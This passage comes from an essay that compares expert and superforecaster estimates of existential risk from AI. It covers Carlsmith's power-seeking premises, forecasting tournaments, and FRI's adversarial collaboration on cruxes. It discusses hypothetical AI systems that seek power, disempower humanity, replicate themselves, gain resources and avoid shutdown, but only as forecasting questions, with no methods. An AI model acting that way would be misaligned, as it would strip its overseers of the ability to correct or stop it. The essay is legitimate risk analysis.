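| Nate Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for premises 4 to 6 | – | – | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
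| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | under 0.001 |
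| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an estimate more than three million times as high as Thorstad's. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low". He expected civilization to respond so incompetently that it could fail even if alignment turned out not to be very hard. He also doubted that there would be useful warnings, because a system that provided one would have to be strong enough to do enormous damage but weak enough for people to stop.

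Thorstad's total is about one in five million, mostly because he gave 0.1% for alignment difficulty (premise 3) and 0.5% for disempowerment. If he had given Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been about 0.7%. In his review, he asked for a better argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. His later paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that the mathematical results meant to establish this don't do so. If he is right, premise 3 loses one of its supports. But a missing proof is a reason to be less sure of the premise, and 0.1% means being almost certain that it's false.

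Kokotajlo gave the highest answers of those who answered all six premises. If we split the gap between him and Thorstad by logarithms, alignment difficulty accounts for 46% of it and disempowerment for 36%. Thorstad is an outlier, though. If we instead compare Kokotajlo with Garfinkel, the next lowest with a full set of answers, alignment difficulty accounts for 34%, disempowerment for 25% and timelines for 20%. Incentives and the final premise matter little in either comparison. So most of the disagreement is about how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power, and whether people could stop AI that does.

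Unlike the other premises, the one about timelines is being settled as time passes. In his review, Aschenbrenner gave APS systems a 25% chance of arriving by 2070. Growiec and Prettner cite his 2024 forecast that AI able to do all economically valuable work would arrive in 2027, and report a median Metaculus forecast of 2032 as of April 2026. Wallace's 10% for this premise now looks very hard to defend. Changing it to 100% raises his total from about 2% to 17%, which is higher than Levinstein's and Nanda's totals.

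That assumes his other answers would stay the same, and they might not. Wallace suspected that nobody would manage to build APS systems without first learning a lot about how AI goals work. If someone builds them without that knowledge, he would have reason to also raise his 30% for alignment difficulty.

People can also work through the premises without seeing anyone else's answers. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported a total of 3%, which he calculated before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He then decided he had put the fourth premise too low and raised his total to about 4%. The closeness of his estimate to Carlsmith's is mildly reassuring, though both worked in the same small field.

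### Where the superforecasters differed

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruited 21 superforecasters to review the report, with funding from Open Philanthropy. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and updated their forecasts. The figures in the table are from the final round, in May 2023.

They reached 1% because they thought people would almost always contain power-seeking AI, though they also thought it was quite likely to be a real problem. They gave all of the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Those three multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him, while the last three multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him.

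Carlsmith moved only a little toward them. He hadn't found their written arguments persuasive, and he regarded their 40% on the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill doesn't help much. But that premise explains little of the gap, since replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their answers only from 0.2% to 0.5%. The main disagreement is over disempowerment, where he said 40% and they said 5%.

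The same forecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. The 6% doesn't contradict the 1%, because it covers another 130 years. People who quote the 1% as these forecasters' view of AI risk in general leave out most of the period the forecasters were worried about.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to get through six stages with roughly even odds at each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his odds at the fourth are much better than even. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. People don't adjust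 their estimates for later steps enough after imagining that the early ones have happened, they overlook other possible routes to the same result, and they avoid assigning probabilities near 100%.

A small example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose AI is either hard to control or easy to control, with even odds. If it's hard, each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. If it's easy, each has a 30% chance. A forecaster who considers any one step by itself should say 60%, and six 60s multiply to 4.7%. But the true chance of catastrophe is

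½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ = 0.27,

or 27%. Each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, so the right answers to the six questions are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. Someone who can't quite imagine having seen the first four steps will put the fifth too low.

Carlsmith accepts in the report that people may fail to update properly and may be reluctant to give high probabilities, in which case adding premises will push the total down. But he replies that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen, and some outcomes do require many steps.

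As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to alignment being much harder than the alternative, and 20% to the resulting systems disempowering humanity on a catastrophic scale. Multiplying these gives 4.6%, close to his original estimate. The agreement is weak evidence, as he more or less says himself, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and was trying to make the versions agree.

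He also accepts other routes to catastrophe. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release a system that didn't look attractive. He therefore treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. Even then, the total leaves out catastrophes caused by people using AI to do harm. Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. A commenter on the *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai* pointed out that a narrow definition of the risk can give readers a false sense of security.

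The wording of premise 3 also leaves out routes, because it compares how hard safe and unsafe systems are to build. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces it with the simpler claim that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with ours. This could easily happen even if safe systems were only slightly harder to build, so a person could reasonably give 40% to Carlsmith's premise and 80% to the simpler one.

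Soares objects to the structure of Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe requires every premise to be true. He thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. For example, survival might require that someone solves alignment, every leading developer adopts the solution, governments stop everyone else from building unsafe systems, and people catch any mistakes in time. Even at 80% each, the chance that all four happen is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of catastrophe. Lifland made a related complaint that the report concentrates on avoiding a catastrophe, when the real goal is to reach a state in which one is very unlikely.

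Carlsmith wrote "positive" versions of his argument, but they don't answer this objection. The shorter one gives a 35% chance that APS systems won't be possible, failing that a 65% chance that alignment won't be much harder, and failing that an 80% chance that the systems won't disempower humanity. Any one of these is still enough to avoid catastrophe, so the total chance of safety is 95%, as before. He reworded the steps as good outcomes but kept the assumption that things go well unless several problems occur together. Soares assumes the opposite, as did some participants in a 2023 project on existential risk.

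A careful forecaster would write both lists and check whether the answers add up to 100%. If they don't, at least one list contains a mistake, and finding it is probably more useful than either total. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the total was 1%. Medians of separate questions don't have to multiply to the median of the total, and a direct guess may be less accurate than the product. Still, both direct estimates were higher than the products, as critics of long chains would expect.

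### Uncertainty about each premise

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), argued that it is a mistake to multiply single best guesses when we are deeply unsure about each one. The essay instead borrowed a method that Ord and two colleagues had used to explain why we see no sign of aliens, and it reached a lower estimate than multiplying best guesses had given. Bates entered it in a prize contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy.

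Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises but assuming that AGI arrives. Multiplying the typical answer to each question gave a risk estimate of 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each question and multiply the picks together, 5,000 times. The typical result was 1.6%. About half of the results were below 3%, and around one in twenty was 50% or higher.

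The typical result falls because a low answer lowers the product more than a high answer can offset. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% would not raise that.

But the probability of catastrophe is the plain average of the possible results, not the typical one. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%. The plain average of Bates's 5,000 results was about 9.6%. If the answers to different questions are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, however unsure people are about each premise. Uncertainty makes low results more common, but it also raises the rare high ones enough to keep the average the same.

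The main objection is that the answers aren't independent. Picking each answer from a different person can combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of disempowerment, even if nobody believes both. In the example of AI that is either hard or easy to control, picking each step separately gives a typical result of about 2%, when the true chance is 27%. Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" in such cases, but found only modest correlations in the survey and thought the conclusion would hold. However, keeping each respondent's answers together gave a plain average of about 17%, though the typical result rose only to 2.3%. Very low answers also had a lot of influence, since dropping the top and bottom tenth of answers to each question raised the typical result to about 7%.

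I don't think the 1.6% should change anyone's estimate much. The spread behind it is more useful, because someone who believes the risk is either tiny or very large has good reason to find out which before deciding what to do. Bates thought the most informative question was whether people could contain a misaligned AI, which is roughly Carlsmith's fifth premise. Self-described experts put the chance of failure at about three in four, and the other respondents put it at about one in two.

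### Working backward from a headline number

Growiec and Prettner work backwards from nine published figures for p(doom), choosing values for the four probabilities in their formula that roughly reproduce each figure. Because the formula counts two routes to doom, it avoids part of the complaint about missing routes. As far as Growiec and Prettner know, nobody has asked the experts what values they would actually give the four probabilities.

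The scenario labeled "Nothing Ever Changes" represents the superforecasters' 0.38% from the 2022 tournament with a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives and a 10% chance for each of the other three steps. The arithmetic works, but the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, a separate group answering a somewhat different question, reasoned quite differently. They gave an 80% chance to APS systems by 2070 and 40% to AGI, so anyone trying to change their minds by arguing that powerful AI was coming would mostly have repeated what they already believed.

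## The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and experts

The superforecasters' 0.38% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, biological threats and climate change. A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI swaps the two numbers, but its count of 80 superforecasters must be wrong, because its table lists 88 who answered the AI questions.

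Ord's book was one reason for holding the tournament. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist Ezra Karger recalled that many people cited Ord's table even though it contained only one person's forecasts. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock wanted to know whether experts on each hazard would give similar numbers, and whether people with a record of accurate forecasting would agree with them.

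Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their answers. Next the organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. People explained their reasoning in writing at every stage, and Karger put the total at more than five million words. Everyone answered the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 questions about nearer events. Matt Clancy, who used the forecasts in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

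Neither group was a random sample. The experts were people who had heard about the project and were willing to spend four months on it. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, so this probably raised the experts' estimates. But Karger thought the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters told him they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong. These absences would have made the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

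### Paying for answers that nobody can check

For the nearer questions, FRI set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to people whose forecasts proved accurate. It also gave cash prizes for persuasion to the people whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. But no one can pay a bonus for being right about extinction by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, partly because good early indicators are hard to find.

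FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The organizer splits skilled forecasters into independent groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully and answer it well can best predict its answer by researching the question just as carefully.

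The paper illustrates this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked to predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or arrive at 500 million after serious work. If all three say zero, they win without doing any work, and none of them gains by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, they can win only by doing it too and matching her answer.

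This argument also assumes that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. That assumption may be reasonable for pandemic deaths, but it is much less reasonable for existential risk, where the careful reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than three million.

A second difficulty is that someone who has learned something the other group doesn't know is better off ignoring it. Karger and Monrad propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who thinks the others are biased also has reason to report the biased answer. Karger and Monrad reply that people with strong track records are unlikely to share a bias, but those track records come from short-range questions.

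To test the method, the researchers randomly divided about 1,500 members of the public into three groups and asked them questions that would soon have answers. One group had no incentive to be accurate, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the results very promising but points out that the third group was predicting the answers of a separate panel of proven forecasters. In the full method, forecasters predict each other's answers, so the experiment didn't really test it.

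In the tournament, participants gave their own long-range forecasts and predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. They could earn money only for predicting other people's forecasts. The published medians are mostly the participants' own forecasts, so nobody had a direct financial reason to get them right.

### The medians

FRI defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. A future in which AI takes control for good but leaves most people alive would count as neither. These are the median estimates for 2100:

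| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

For each single hazard, "experts" means the specialists in that hazard. The tournament had about 30 specialists in AI and only about ten in nuclear weapons, so the nuclear median could easily have been different with other participants.

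The superforecasters also put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, nearly twice their figure for AI. They gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. For natural pathogens, their figures were 1% and 0.0018%. FRI collected the pathogen figures in a separate survey after the tournament because its funders worried that open discussion would spread dangerous information.

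The two groups agreed on asteroids and similar hazards, for which there is a long record. This is evidence against the idea that experts in this field are pessimistic about every risk. The superforecasters were also fairly close to Ord on nuclear war (0.074% against his 0.1%) and on natural hazards. But his figure for AI is 26 times theirs, and his figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times theirs. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and cover outcomes besides extinction, which may explain some of the difference for AI but seems unlikely to explain a factor of 300 for pathogens.

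Most of the gap between superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI comes from disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure gives a rough chance that such a catastrophe would go on to kill almost everyone, which is 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. Measured by logarithms, as with Carlsmith's premises, the disagreement about catastrophe accounts for about 84% of the gap.

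The groups' disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between their risk estimates. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the survey.) The ratio of the experts' figure to the superforecasters' thus fell from about nine to six. When FRI moved the deadline for extinction to 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%, a ratio of a little over two. Some of the superforecasters' optimism about this century evidently came from believing that disaster would take longer.

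The superforecasters also expected AI to change the economy much less than the AI experts did. They gave a 2% to 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the AI experts gave 25%. In the written debates, people with low estimates of AI risk argued that regulators would step in, that nobody would hand critical systems to an AI they distrusted, and that killing millions of people in remote places would be very hard and of little use to an AI. People with high estimates replied that AI would be too useful to keep out of critical systems, that safety work was falling behind, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

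When Clancy tried to work out whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the dangers, the answer depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' or the experts' forecasts. Yet both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the hazards. A superforecaster can think extinction from AI is very unlikely and still think too few people are working to prevent it.

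### Two reasons to doubt the exact figures

Participants who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters at this task and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts. If people who predict their colleagues well also predict the world well, the median of 0.38% for all superforecasters may be too high. But the top fifth of experts was only five people. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters scored better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers.

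FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When FRI removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the smallest one left, so the second answer may be no better than the first. FRI did not try this with the superforecasters or experts. They are more used to small probabilities and would probably change their estimates less, but nobody knows how much less. Even a tenfold change would matter as much as the whole disagreement between the two groups.

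### Why so few minds changed

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this narrowing to persuasion, since people could have been reacting to the same news. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

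Dropout was much higher among experts (51%) than superforecasters (19%), which makes any change over time harder to interpret. Karger suspected that those who left wouldn't have changed their estimates much anyway.

Several participants blamed the format in comments on FRI's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. The teams had about a dozen members, most of them anonymous. Another participant had wanted to set up calls, and doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated subjects. Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found some of them excellent, though others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In some exchanges, an expert cited Ord's figures, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one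 philosopher's opinion, and the argument went no further.

These complaints are fair, but a better format might not have helped much. A 2023 follow-up project gave 22 people far more time and structure to debate AI alone, and they hardly converged either.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the disagreement persisted because people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when no result will show whether they were right. If the participants had been weighing evidence impartially, four months of sharing it should have brought them closer together. In support, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

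This evidence also fits a more innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only above a certain level of ability would make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for later. People often overestimate how many others agree with them, and doing so doesn't show that they are wrong about AI. The same motive could also have kept superforecasters from taking unfamiliar arguments seriously.

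Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. They may have had a general belief about how fragile civilization is, which arguments about AI alone would do little to change. Karger pointed out that the hazards themselves could also be linked, for instance if better AI makes it easier to build biological weapons.

### What the first 38 results showed

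By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

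Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions suited both rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. Neither rule helps with extinction, since a rule that predicts no change would forecast survival even in the year extinction occurred.

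Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what then happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
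| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because all four stem from language models improving faster than almost anyone expected. The evidence is therefore closer to a single surprise, which would favor the experts by perhaps three to one. Multiplying the four ratios, as if the results were independent, would favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

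That is still a reason to trust the experts more about the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to trust them more about whether AI will kill everyone. Even if the superforecasters were certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their own conditional forecasts would raise their estimate of that risk only to about 1%.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 600,000, but the real figure was 10,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better forecasts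 about AI may partly reflect a tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own field.

### Accuracy so far and beliefs about extinction

FRI then checked whether the participants with the most accurate short-range forecasts tended to give higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The tournament's most accurate forecasters so far did not have a distinctive view of extinction risk, so adopting their view can't settle the argument.

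This doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging existential risk. Scores on 38 questions depend heavily on luck, and luck hides any real relationship. Roughly,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill).

If that share is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as only 0.15. With about 150 people, chance alone regularly produces correlations of that size, so FRI could easily have missed the true one. The participants' scores also covered a narrow range, since most of them were capable forecasters, and such small differences in score can't be used to predict much else.

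When Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, he found little difference between their median forecasts for the next few years, so the results also can't show which group's view of AI is more accurate. He had said in 2024, before the scoring, that he expected the picture to be "muddled" for this reason. If AI progress starts out almost flat and later accelerates sharply, people can agree about the early years even if they disagree completely about what follows.

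The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will show who forecasts well over five to eight years, and whether those people hold different views about extinction. Some of the questions also divide the groups more sharply. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one, since both groups thought that outcome was much more likely.

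## The 2023 search for questions that would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again, this time with 22 people and AI as the only subject. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, usually with a moderator, to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). *Risk Analysis* published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

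Eleven of the participants were skeptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. Nine of them were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search. Because FRI chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

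The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this strictly, as either human extinction or a period of at least a million years, beginning before 2100, in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. One skeptic calculated that an economy that small would mean the deaths of at least 85% of the present population. The definition excluded a future in which AI permanently ruled billions of fairly prosperous people, though many people would call that an existential catastrophe. The most worried participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% during the project after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive.

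Over eight weeks, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants a median of 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's position before looking for cruxes. FRI gave the skeptics extra reading on AI risk and arranged for them to question specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

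By the end of the project, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. The two groups still did not overlap, since the highest estimate among skeptics was 2% and the lowest among concerned participants was 2.4%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said their reason was that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so they might have done so without the project. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered theirs, and the group's average fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

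People in adversarial collaborations seldom give up their positions. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Some of those scholars had run new studies with their opponents, which forecasters arguing about 2100 could not do.

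### Misunderstanding explains little of the gap

Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. To check, FRI asked everyone at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Concerned participants could explain the skeptics' view that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is extremely hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain why the other side thought alignment was an unsolved technical problem and why competition might make developers careless.

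If unfamiliarity with the arguments had been the main cause of the disagreement, 80 hours of reading and debate should have moved the median skeptic by more than 0.02 percentage points. However, the concerned participants put in less than half as many hours as the skeptics. Listing an argument is also easier than understanding why someone finds it convincing, and a few people on each side still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

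### Measuring how much a question matters

Two people who understand each other may still expect different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should agree more once those years have passed. Participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, all but one with a deadline around 2030. Participants estimated the probability that the answer to each question would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it was. FRI then used the law of total probability to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

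A good crux has to be able to move someone's estimate, and it also has to have a reasonable chance of doing so. FRI combined the two in a measure called the value of information, which is how much of their uncertainty about the main event a person expects to lose by learning the answer. It measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a probability is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%:

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p).

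With U for the catastrophe and C for the crux, the value of information is

H(P(U)) − [P(C) H(P(U|C)) + P(not C) H(P(U|not C))].

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. This person sees a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it did. If it did not, the estimate would have to fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%. The entropy is 0.2173 now. It would rise to 0.2575 if AI showed the ability, leaving the person less certain, and fall to 0.1887 if it did not. The weighted average of those two is 0.2128, so the value of information is 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045.

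Being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.2173 to this person, and no question could be worth more. The crux is therefore worth about 2.1% of the maximum, which is a good score by this project's standards.

A question scores zero if its answer wouldn't change someone's estimate, however dramatic the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data, includes a participant called Eve (all names are aliases). Eve put the chance of catastrophe at 3%, and saw a 15% chance both that AI would play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks and that some breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. If that happened, Eve's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would still be 3%.

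A question can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. FRI therefore also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much the disagreement between two people should shrink once they know the answer. It measured the disagreement between estimates a and b as

(a − b) × [log₁₀(a/(1 − a)) − log₁₀(b/(1 − b))].

Suppose Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive, and Bob gives it a 1% chance. Both put the chance of doom at 60% if AGI arrives. If it never does, Alice's estimate is still 60%, but Bob's is 0.4%. Alice's overall estimate is therefore 60% and Bob's is about 1%, which makes their disagreement about 1.28. It will fall to zero if AGI arrives and grow to about 1.53 if it doesn't. FRI weights these outcomes using the geometric mean of the pair's odds, which gives each outcome a 50% probability here. The expected disagreement is then 0.77, so the value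 of discrimination is about 0.52, or 40% of the original disagreement. A negative value would mean that learning the answer is expected to increase the disagreement.

### The best questions that anyone found

The table gives each group's median answers to some of the questions. The figures in a row might not satisfy the law of total probability, because each is the median of a separate set of answers.

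| Question, with a deadline around 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
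| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | 65% | 25% | 16% | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
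| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do all three things. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

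Even so, it would close only about a twentieth of the gap for a typical pair. Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, gave these answers:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

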